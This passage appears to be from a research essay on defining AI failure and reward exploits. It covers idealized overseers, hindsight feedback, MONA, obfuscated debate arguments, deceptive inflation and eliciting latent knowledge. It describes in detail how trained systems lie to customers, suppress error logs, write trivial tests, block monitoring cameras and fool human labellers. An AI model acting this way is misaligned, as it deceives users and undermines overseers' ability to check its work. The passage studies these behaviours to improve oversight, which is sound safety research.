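We have not yet said whether the overseer's verdict is very good evidence that the output is bad or is what makes it bad. The philosopher David Enoch has an example that separates these two readings, and Sobel (2009) quotes it and tries to answer it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*.

Someone who wants to know the time has reason to charge and clean their watch before reading it, because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and nobody would have this reason to charge or clean it.

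If the overseer's verdict is evidence, it is evidence about an independent fact, such as whether the coating poisons people. Each improvement in I then has to make the verdict more likely to match that fact, which we can partly test by trying the same improvement on questions whose answers we know. On this view, even an ideal overseer can be wrong. V is then really the independent fact, and "what an ideal overseer would reject" measures failure very well but does not define it.

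If the verdict is what makes the output bad, the overseer cannot be wrong, but we can no longer defend the choice of I by saying that it makes the verdict more accurate. Enoch argues that people who hold this kind of view about value have no good replacement for that defence. They could say that idealized responses agree better with our convictions about what is good, but Enoch answers that one could construct many theories that agree with our convictions, so a theory needs some further reason in its favour. A red team would face the same objection if it kept adjusting its description of the idealized overseer until the overseer rejected every output the team already disliked.

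Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour a person likes best, a careful tester would clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, so that toothpaste does not spoil whichever flavour comes first. These precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, so they are not arbitrary, and the tester doesn't need a prior view about which flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel argues that we should likewise give authority to a person's informed desires because they respond to the option as it really is. Someone who desperately wants to marry a high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage that the two of them could not actually have.

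Sobel is writing about what is good for a person, but the argument applies fairly well to reviewers. A reviewer who approves the coating in version (a) thinks that it leaches nothing, so she approves a harmless coating that the model did not propose. If she is told about the toxin, her verdict is about the real proposal. The argument therefore justifies adding facts to I and removing deception. It gives much less reason to make the overseer more consistent, or cleverer than she needs to be to understand the proposal. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this defence to the extent that it fails to provide an accurate picture of the options.

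Enoch was not persuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But according to Sobel, Enoch had already conceded that the objection has much less force against people who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. A developer who openly stipulates an ideal reviewer as a working standard is in roughly that position.

I think the right reading depends on the output. Even an ideal verdict can't make poisoned water safe to drink, so in versions (a) and (b) the overseer's verdict can only be evidence of whether the output is a failure. In version (c), everyone already knows how long the coating lasts and how many streets the city would have to dig up. The only open question is how much people care about each, and their considered verdict plausibly settles the matter. The DeepMind wording fits the first reading better, since reflection "on the correct decision" suggests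 that a correct decision exists before anyone reflects.

### Ideal judges who disagree

On either reading, the definition has a problem if different idealizations of the same judge give different verdicts. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that this is normal. Horne imagines an agent called Greenie who wants health, happiness, good relationships and interesting work, and cares very strongly about the environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, Greenie might become a conservationist, a marine biologist or a green-technology banker. She might also become a violent eco-terrorist, because nothing in the idealization rules that out. A single ideal Greenie might survey all these lives and find them equally good, in which case she would have no advice to give. Or there might be several ideal Greenies who find one another repulsive, although they all began as the same person.

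Horne considers several ways to choose among the ideal selves. We could prefer the most coherent or elegant one, but if coherence and elegance are part of being ideal, all the candidates already have them. We could prefer the one closest to the actual person, but then we have to decide whether to measure closeness by the number of values preserved, by their strength or by how long the person has held them. Besides, we idealized the person because the actual person makes mistakes. We could let the ideal selves vote, but under some voting rules no option wins. Horne concludes that the actual person is free to choose which ideal self to trust.

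Horne's conclusion, applied to AI outputs, means that the developer picks the ideal reviewer. This seems honest, but it returns the decision to the ordinary people whose judgement the definition was meant to improve on. Asking idealized developers to pick is no better, because someone first has to say how to idealize the developers.

The order in which a judge learns things may matter too. Sobel mentions his earlier argument that nobody can find out what each possible first kiss would be like, because after one of them the rest are no longer first. A reviewer who reads a moving account of a poisoning before the engineering data may end up with different priorities from one who reads the data first, even if both read everything.

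The overseer definition can often work without settling how to fill in I. If every reasonable way of filling it in leads to rejection, the output is bad. A conservationist and a banker would both reject pipes that they know will poison a city. That leaves disagreement only over outputs like the coating in version (c), which need their own rule. Christiano and colleagues have a similar hope for the chain of successors. In their view, early members only have to answer questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether people are alive and healthy, and if those answers become unclear, something has already gone wrong.

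This reply is weaker for heavily optimised systems, which tend to produce unfamiliar outputs. Reasonable idealizations of the overseer presumably agree most about familiar outputs, so they could disagree about a larger share of outputs as systems become more capable.

### Manipulation that survives reflection

Giving a judge more time to reflect also gives manipulation more time to take effect. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants to maximize the number of paperclips in the world and designs a ten-second advertisement. Someone watches it and five years later concludes, after much thought, that paperclips are wonderful and that making them is a good way to spend a life. An observer would see nothing wrong during those five years. If V is the person's verdict after reflection, the advertisement did no harm by that standard.

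This is a reward exploit against the idealized overseer. The marketer searched through many advertisements for one that would produce approval, which is a form of best-of-n selection. Adding more years of reflection does not remove the effect.

Christiano and colleagues reply that such manipulation is rare unless somebody selects for it. Before watching anything, the person had no strong preference between this advertisement and many others, so the futures that follow from them all looked equally good. We can therefore average the verdicts across those futures:

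V(a) = (V₁(a) + V₂(a) + … + Vₙ(a)) / n,

where Vᵢ(a) is the verdict on outcome a that the person would reach after watching advertisement i. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 1,000 advertisements, that one of them leads to full approval of the paperclips (a score of 1) and that the other 999 lead to rejection (a score of 0). Then V is 0.001. Nobody has to work out how the advertisement operates, or even notice that it was manipulative.

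Averaging fails when most versions of a person would judge badly. In another of their examples, people stay sane only in roughly the atmosphere they evolved in, and any other mixture of gases slowly drives them mad without an obvious symptom. Most possible atmospheres would drive a person mad, so the average verdict is mad too. Christiano and colleagues would therefore overrule the average in favour of the conditions most like those in which people have lived so far. They deliberately don't favour whatever would happen by default, because the default may include a marketer.

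The same problem arises on a smaller scale. Suppose that only one of a thousand possible reviewers reads an obscure paper that should change everybody's mind about the coating. In the average, the other 999 outvote that reviewer as easily as they would outvote the paperclip enthusiast. So averaging is safe only if the facts that a judge ought to have are already in I, and it works as a supplement to the other idealizations.

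An AI system could also make people easier to please. Persuading the city's future residents to love their pipes might be simpler than installing good ones. Christiano and colleagues would block this by having people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the system gains nothing by changing the residents of the future being judged. Both this approach and averaging require the system to predict what people would think in circumstances that never arise, and Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could get such predictions from it.

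### A flaw that no debater can find

An overseer with a realistic amount of time needs AI helpers, and the helpers can fail to expose a bad argument even if one of them is honest. Suppose a model argues that the coating is safe by splitting the claim into 200 smaller claims about chemistry, temperature and wear. One is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only guess, with a 1 in 200 chance of picking the false claim. If the guess is wrong, the judge checks a true claim and finds no error. Shah and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and trace it to a 2020 analysis by Beth Barnes.

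The flaw is hard to find even though nobody is hiding it. If a debater knowingly made a false statement, the other copy could expose it, since the two copies know much the same things. Here the dishonest debater needs only a plausible argument for a false conclusion and does not have to know where the flaw is.

An overseer with unlimited time would check all 200 claims and reject the argument, so the problem does not affect the most extreme form of the definition. It does affect an overseer with a few days and two debating models, which somebody might actually approximate. For that overseer, "help from AI systems" can make the verdict worse, because a long argument that survives a debate is more convincing than no argument.

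Debate researchers have fixed a similar weakness before. In the original form of debate, a dishonest debater could call a statement true in one line of argument and false in another, because the judge sees only one line. Cross-examination fixes this by letting a debater ask a copy of the opponent about the statement, without the copy having any memory of the current argument, and then hold the opponent to the answer. This does not help with obfuscated arguments, where the dishonest debater can stay consistent. Shah and colleagues still listed obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem in April 2025.

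Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed later in 2025, is a partial answer. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. A prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument can't make a good challenge, so it loses the advantage that obfuscation gave it. Under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one.

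The most important condition is stability, which means that tiny changes in the estimates must not greatly change the answer to the main question. Some safety arguments may not meet this condition. Suppose the coating is safe only if all 200 claims are true, and the claims are independent. If each claim has a 99.9% probability of being true, the coating has an 82% chance of being safe. If each has a 99% probability, the chance falls to 13%.

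## Failure as what later consequences reveal

The second definition of failure uses the observed consequences of an output instead of predicting them through debates or ideal reviewers. Here V is the value of what happens, up to some chosen date, because somebody used the output, and V_N is that value when N years of consequences are counted. The coating in version (b) has a low V_N once N reaches eight, even though every reviewer and the model itself had good reason to approve it. Somebody still has to decide which results are good, but few people would dispute that a toxin in drinking water is bad.

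### Advice and what comes of it

The definition suits advice especially well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an adviser's usefulness depends on what the person does next and how that turns out, as well as on the advice itself. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution gains nothing from a fluent, friendly answer if the set that arrives doesn't have it.

In their model, a person talks to an AI system until time k and then acts. The person's utility over the next N steps is

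U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N,

where sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the person's action, r measures how well the two suit the person's preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later results count for less. Let EU(s, z) be the average utility when the world is in state s and the person leaves the conversation in state of mind z. The person doesn't know s, so there are two ways to estimate the value of the conversation:

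- The foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that the person now believes possible, weighted by b(s | z), the person's belief after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that a world model considers possible. A world model is a system that predicts outcomes, and this one has not read the conversation.

The state of mind z affects the foresight value in two ways. It determines what the person will do, which is how advice is supposed to help. It also determines what the person expects to happen, so an adviser can raise the foresight value just by raising expectations. The hindsight value depends on z only through what the person does.

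Suppose that a television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper, one without it is worth −1, and no purchase is worth 0. None of the sets in the shop has 8K, but a chatbot claims that one does, and the shopper is 95% convinced. The foresight value of the lie is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If the chatbot were honest, the shopper would buy nothing, for a value of 0. Training therefore favours the lie if the shopper rates the conversation before the television arrives. If the shopper rates it afterwards, the lie is worth −1 and training favours honesty.

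### Training a shop assistant on outcomes

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The customer could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see a table of each option's price and eight features, while the customer had one firm requirement and had to ask about the options. The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, made the purchase and compared pairs of conversations. These comparisons produced 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation in each task, and the researchers tested the trained chatbots on another 1,200 cases.

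Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the conversations before learning how the purchase had turned out. Under what the paper calls partial hindsight, the customer compared them after learning whether the chosen product met the requirement.

The researchers set V to 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys an unsuitable product. If the customer buys a suitable product, V is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $800 when a suitable product was available for $600 scores 600/800 = 0.75.

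These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning with a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the preference pairs.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
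| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something unsuitable, since only unsuitable purchases score below 0. Yet the customers were almost perfectly satisfied.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in ten of the scenarios, half with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on hindsight. Before learning the outcome, the two groups gave almost the same ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. Buyers could also return the product, and the regret rate was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. The immediate ratings therefore did not show which chatbot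 was better.

These results are good evidence that it is better to judge advice by its outcome than by a forecast from the person the adviser has just influenced. They are weaker evidence that anyone needs to wait for the outcome, because a reviewer with the product table could have caught the lie before the sale. In these experiments, the customer later learns a fact that the chatbot already had. The experiments don't include anything like version (b) of the coating, a much harder case in which nobody has the fact until the harm occurs.

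### When the outcome is simulated

The outcomes in training also came from a model, because collecting real ones would have meant selling thousands of people the wrong television. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes need not matter, because they do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes. Their results give this some support, since PPO still produced a true utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately than the larger model.

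As argued, the chatbot can't cause the simulator to make a mistake, but it can steer customers towards purchases whose outcomes the simulator already predicts wrongly. If the simulator wrongly represents a cheap television as having 8K, it will predict a satisfied customer whenever someone buys that set, and training will reward the chatbot for recommending it. A simulated outcome is a score that is available now, so in our terms it belongs to R. In version (b), a simulator with no evidence of the toxin would predict clean water.

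The simulated customers seem reasonably realistic for this task. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and the simulated customer could match the majority in all ten even if the true agreement rate were 75% or 80%.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, raises a more basic objection to training on outcomes. Such training can lead to *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score through several steps that work only in combination. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests with the reward the program earned, so the model learned to write correct but trivially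 easy tests. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

Their method, MONA, rewards each step only for its immediate result plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. A model trained this way had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. In another experiment, on loan applications, they replaced the forecast with the actual outcome after a frozen copy of a model finished the task. The hacking came back because the trained model learned to write its part in a way that influenced the frozen model's decision.

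Farquhar and colleagues discuss *RLHS*. They accept that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as telling a customer what they want to hear, which is the problem hindsight feedback addresses. They argue that for future systems more capable than people, it will be safer to train on forecasts and to deal with single-step hacks by other means. Another drawback of MONA is that a system trained on what overseers expect to work would probably never learn a move like "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant.

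I think the two papers disagree less about failure than they seem to. Both aim for a training score that the system can't corrupt, but they differ on whether forecasts or outcomes are easier to corrupt. Both tested their methods by measuring results that weren't used in training. Move 37 also supports judging by consequences, since the game showed that the expert judges were wrong. But Go is an easy case, because a game ends within hours and everyone agrees who won.

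### Luck

In version (d), a freak flood strips a sound coating from the pipes. If V is the actual outcome, this coating counts as a failure, and a red team would have to conclude that it had fooled the reviewers who approved it. Good luck causes the opposite mistake. If the city happened to replace its pipes in the seventh year, the coating in version (a) would never harm anyone and count as a success.

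The natural fix is to use the expected outcome, which averages over the ways things could have gone. Both of Liang and colleagues' values are averages of this kind. But the average, and therefore the verdict, depends on which probabilities we use. The coating in version (b) was very unlikely to do harm given the evidence that anyone had, but almost certain to do so given its actual chemistry.

A sensible compromise is to hold fixed the facts about the output itself, including those nobody knew, and to average over outside events such as the weather. The coatings in (a) and (b) are then failures, and the one in (d) is not. The boundary between the output and outside events is partly a convention, because the coating's tendency to come off in a flood is also a fact about it, and we would call that tendency a defect in a city that flooded every spring.

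However, nobody can observe an expected outcome. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note that we can observe whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was. A coating with a 1% chance of poisoning a city in any given year has a 92% chance of causing no poisoning there in eight years. Even if many cities used it, we would need about 300 city-years without a poisoning to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence.

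### How long to wait

If the city stops watching after seven years, it will count a coating that leaches a toxin in the eighth as a success. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on this sort of error. When an evaluator compares two systems by their results up to step N, the difference in utility is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results of a single step. The bound shrinks towards zero as N grows, so a long enough horizon comes as close as one likes to an unlimited one.

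How long that is depends on γ. Let each step be a year and γ = 0.95, so that each year counts 5% less than the one before. After seven years, the possible error is still 66% of the largest possible difference, because 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. Reducing it to 1% takes about 90 years. With γ = 0.5 it takes only six, but the toxin in the eighth year would then hardly count. The theorem is therefore reassuring in the television example but not very helpful in the pipe example. A red team can avoid the wait by using past decisions whose outcomes it already knows, though a new coating has no such record.

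People's opinion of a model's behaviour can change within a few weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of such behaviour.

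Their results also show that determining V requires choosing an outcome to measure as well as a date. Over the four weeks, people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions enjoyed the conversations less but became sadder each week about ending them. They did not find these versions more helpful, and the month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychosocial health. These versions would therefore count as a success if V measured only attachment, but not if it measured health.

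### What would have happened anyway

The definition counts only what happens *because* somebody used the output, so V has to be the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading an outcome can be without this comparison. Most of the study's 2,302 British participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed its advice.

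Participants who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not, and their well-being improved more. People in the hobby group who followed a suggestion reported the same advantage, and the groups did not differ in overall well-being at the follow-up. Without this control group, the difference would have looked like evidence of good advice. Participants chose whether to follow the advice, so people who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow it and to feel better.

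A randomised trial can measure the average effect of a chatbot's advice on thousands of people, but not the effect of a single output. The city lines its pipes only once, so someone has to estimate what would have happened with the usual product, and that estimate may be wrong in the same way as the original reviews.

Liang and colleagues describe a failure of their own method that has this cause. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A cost $950 and option B cost $770, and both had adjustable racks, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A did. The customer bought A, found that the racks adjusted and had no reason to complain. The researchers can score the purchase at 770/950 ≈ 0.81 because they have the whole table of options. The customer never learns about the missing 0.19, because the outcome of buying A gives no information about the other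 dishwashers.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A city that learns from outcomes has to live through them. That is acceptable when a mistake can be reversed, as when a customer returns a bad television, but not when the city has been poisoned. Most theories of learning from experience ignore this difference. Plaut and colleagues explain that the usual algorithms more or less try every behaviour and see what works, which is safe only if every mistake is recoverable.

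Their own model drops that assumption. At each step t, an agent has a probability μₜ of avoiding catastrophe, so its chance of surviving T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. Small risks compound quickly, and an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent never observes the μₜ. It can ask a mentor what to do, but it should need the mentor less and less often.

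The paper first proves that, in general, any algorithm that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. It then adds two assumptions, that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and that the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. Under these assumptions, the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), uses the same basic idea that the agent acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

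The definition can still be true, since a coating that will poison a city is bad whether or not anyone can safely find out by using it. But the definition can't serve as a test for such outputs, which is also why Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment lacks safe feedback loops. Plaut and colleagues' solution relies on a mentor who is available now to judge outputs. It guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so if the mentor would have approved the coating, the agent will too.

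### Outcomes seen through records

People often can't see an outcome even after it has happened, although we have so far assumed they can. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant had distorted users' beliefs, values or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with the potential for such distortion. They did so much less often than usual when they had acted on the advice and expressed regret, but still more often than usual when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still held the belief. The paper also notes that people who come to regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

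*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves what happens when training relies on feedback from people who see only part of what occurred. Let s be a complete sequence of events and G(s) its true value. The evaluator sees only a record O(s), forms a belief about which sequences could have produced it, and judges their average value, called the apparent value G_obs(s). For a policy π, let J(π) be the average true value and J_obs(π) the average apparent value. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback then finds a policy that maximises J_obs.

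The evaluator can err in either direction. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the results of policy π, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻(π) be the average underestimate. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than for the reference. The policy looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
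- *Overjustification* means that E⁻ and J are both lower than for the reference. The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but its real results are worse. Their example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record. Take a policy π_obs that maximises J_obs but not J, and a policy π* that maximises J but not J_obs. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The proof takes a few lines. For any policy,

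J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. Since this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, π_obs must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the user reads only a log. The agent can skip a difficult package, try to install it normally, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attempts fail, a success is worth 10, a failure is worth −6, skipping is worth 0, and suppressing the messages subtracts 1. A normal attempt is then worth 2 on average and a suppressed attempt 1. But a suppressed failure leaves no message in the log, and the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent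 skipped the package and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The user therefore values this outcome at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7. If the user values successes at 10, suppression appears to be worth 4.65 on average, compared with 2 for honest logging, so training will favour it. Honest logging would appear better only if the user thought a missing message had at least an 86% chance of meaning a hidden failure.

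In another of their examples, the problem extends to luck, which the policy does not control. The trained policy hides bad luck and accepts some loss to reveal good luck.

Lang and colleagues show that correcting for the evaluator's limited view can fail even with unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed the messages, and the user thinks the two cases equally likely. The user's choices then depend only on the average value of the two cases. Values of 10 without suppression and 9 with it have the same average as 0 and 19, and a learner that settled on the second pair would conclude that the user likes suppressed messages. In general, a learner can't use feedback to distinguish two sets of values if their difference averages to zero under every belief that the evaluator might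 form from a record. The correction works in some settings, where no such difference exists apart from a harmless constant. In three of four small experiments, a learner that took the user's limited view into account found the best policy where an ordinary learner did not, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

Later work has refined parts of this account. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an action as interfering if it leaves the person with less informative evidence about the world than another available action would. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw, so that it doesn't link the evaluator's verdict to events the evaluator missed. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact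 Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model that uses only the current observation can't distinguish situations that look alike but have different histories, whereas one that tracks the probable state of the world can. These are better ways of using a record, but they can't supply missing measurements.

Liang and colleagues object that Lang and colleagues count only what happens during the interaction, not its later effects on the user. That is true of the examples, but the proof doesn't depend on when the events happen. The sequence s could include eight years of water quality, with O(s) as the city's test reports. The proof also assumes that the AI system does not write the record itself. Lang and colleagues mention, but leave aside, the harder case of a system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing.

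A system can also interfere with the instruments. Farquhar and colleagues used a simple grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a block going in. Ordinary training over a long enough horizon produced an agent that blocked the camera's view with one block and then collected the reward for both blocks. Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report describes a similar case in which someone tampers with the camera that guards a diamond.

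Records can mislead even if nobody tampers with them. The city in version (b) probably tests its water for a fixed list of substances, which would not include an unknown toxin. Some residents fall ill in the ninth year, their doctors blame other causes, and the city keeps reporting that its water is clean. The coating is still a failure by this definition, because V depends on what happens to the residents, not on what the reports contain, but nobody may ever find out.

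## Failure as what the model itself knows

The coating leaches the same toxin in versions (a) and (b), but the model had information about the toxin only in (a). Under the third definition of failure, an output is an exploit if the model that produced it has information showing that the judge's approval is mistaken. The coating in (a) is therefore an exploit, and the one in (b) is an ordinary mistake. This distinction doesn't depend on imagining an ideal reviewer or waiting eight years, but applying it requires finding out what information the model had.

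### Errors that the producer can predict

The definition comes from informed oversight, where a judge sets a producer's rewards without seeing its thoughts. The judge's score should be an "efficient estimate" of value relative to the producer. Economists use "efficient" similarly for share prices. An efficient price may turn out to be badly wrong, but an ordinary investor can't tell in advance whether it is too high or too low.

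Let K be all the information that the producer uses in choosing an output, including steps that the judge never sees, and put R and V on the same scale. R is efficient relative to the producer if, for every output y that the producer could choose,

E[R(y) − V(y) | K] = 0,

where E[… | K] is the average over everything that K leaves uncertain. In words, the judge may make mistakes, but the producer's information gives no reason to expect an error in one direction rather than the other. Every output's expected score then equals its expected value, so the producer does best by V when it does best by R.

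This is slightly stricter than good incentives require. If the judge overrates every output by one point, the producer can predict the error but gains nothing from it. A predictable error distorts the producer's incentives when it is larger for some outputs than for others.

Suppose the coating is worth 9 if it is harmless and 0 if it is toxic, and the reviewers give it 9. They give the usual product its true value of 8. If the model's information implies a 40% chance of a toxin, the coating's expected value is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, and the reviewers overrate it by a predictable 3.6 points. A model that maximises R still proposes the coating, because 9 is more than 8, even though the usual product is better given the model's information. If the chance of a toxin is 1%, the coating's expected value is 8.91 and it is the better choice. The two products have equal expected value when the chance of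 a toxin is one in nine.

Efficiency also depends on the model producing the output. The same reviewers, giving the same scores, could be efficient relative to a model that knows little chemistry but inefficient relative to a successor that knows more, so they can become exploitable without getting worse at judging.

### The diamond in the vault

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues treat this as a problem of getting information out of a model. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. An AI system operates the devices because the plans are too complicated for people to follow. People can still watch the room through a camera.

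The core of the system is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage gets a high rating. In our terms, R is the rating and V is whether the diamond is safe.

A thorough enough search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show a false picture. The footage would look perfect, so R would be high. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. Sophisticated enough plans might defeat any number of sensors, and the researchers think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

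If a predictor correctly predicts that a camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has replaced the camera's picture with a fake one, its calculations must take the replacement into account. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore proposes attaching a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. Someone could then ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and, if the answer is no, reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

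### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Nobody knows the right answers in the hard cases, so the obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy ones. A weak AI system operates the vault, and people can follow everything it does, so they label each video with answers they are sure of. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

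Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They suppose that the predictor and the person each represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of linked variables. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the point that the diamond occupies, checks whether that point is inside the vault, and answers accordingly.
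- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from watching, and gives that as the answer.

T(x) is the translator's answer in scenario x, and H(x) is the simulator's. The training labels come from people who watched the footage, so they equal H(x). In every easy scenario the people are right, so T(x) = H(x) and neither reporter makes errors. When a thief tampers with the camera in a way that no person could detect, T(x) is "no" and H(x) is "yes". The labels do not favour either reporter.

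Mistakes in the labels make training more likely to produce the human simulator. If there are 10,000 labelled videos and the tampering fooled people in 20 of them, the direct translator's answers contradict 20 labels while the human simulator's match them all, so the simulator scores better in training. Christiano and colleagues would reduce such mistakes by penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and by training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. They treat data errors as a secondary problem, however, because training could produce the human simulator even from perfect labels.

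The human simulator is itself a reward exploit if its output is that a stolen diamond is safe. The people who label its answers give full reward to a false answer if it convinces them. Asking the model what it knows therefore recreates the original problem, but with a simpler kind of output.

### Attempts to separate them

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer then gets the wrong answer in training.

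But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred flaws, still passes. It will fail later if a stronger system exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows. Giving the operator AI assistants extends what people can understand, but a system could still exploit facts beyond that. Learning by training a network may also take far fewer resources than learning by science, so a model could predict how proteins fold long before anyone, even with AI help, could explain why.

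Another approach is to penalise features that only the human simulator should have. The simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only something like a dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor while the model of a person stays the same size, so the simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough. A predictor that works with atoms or fields, for example, needs a longer translation into "diamond" than one that works with solid objects.

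Another idea is to penalise reporters for using results from late in the predictor's computation. The translator can stop once the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator seems to need the finished footage. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it, so the simulator can answer earlier than the translator.

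These counterexamples show that each method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case because they worry that a method that works on today's models could fail soon after models surpass people. They also leave some approaches open, such as penalising computation time on a training set designed so that honest translation takes less computation. The simplest training might still work on real models, but experiments would need to test this.

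### What counts as knowing

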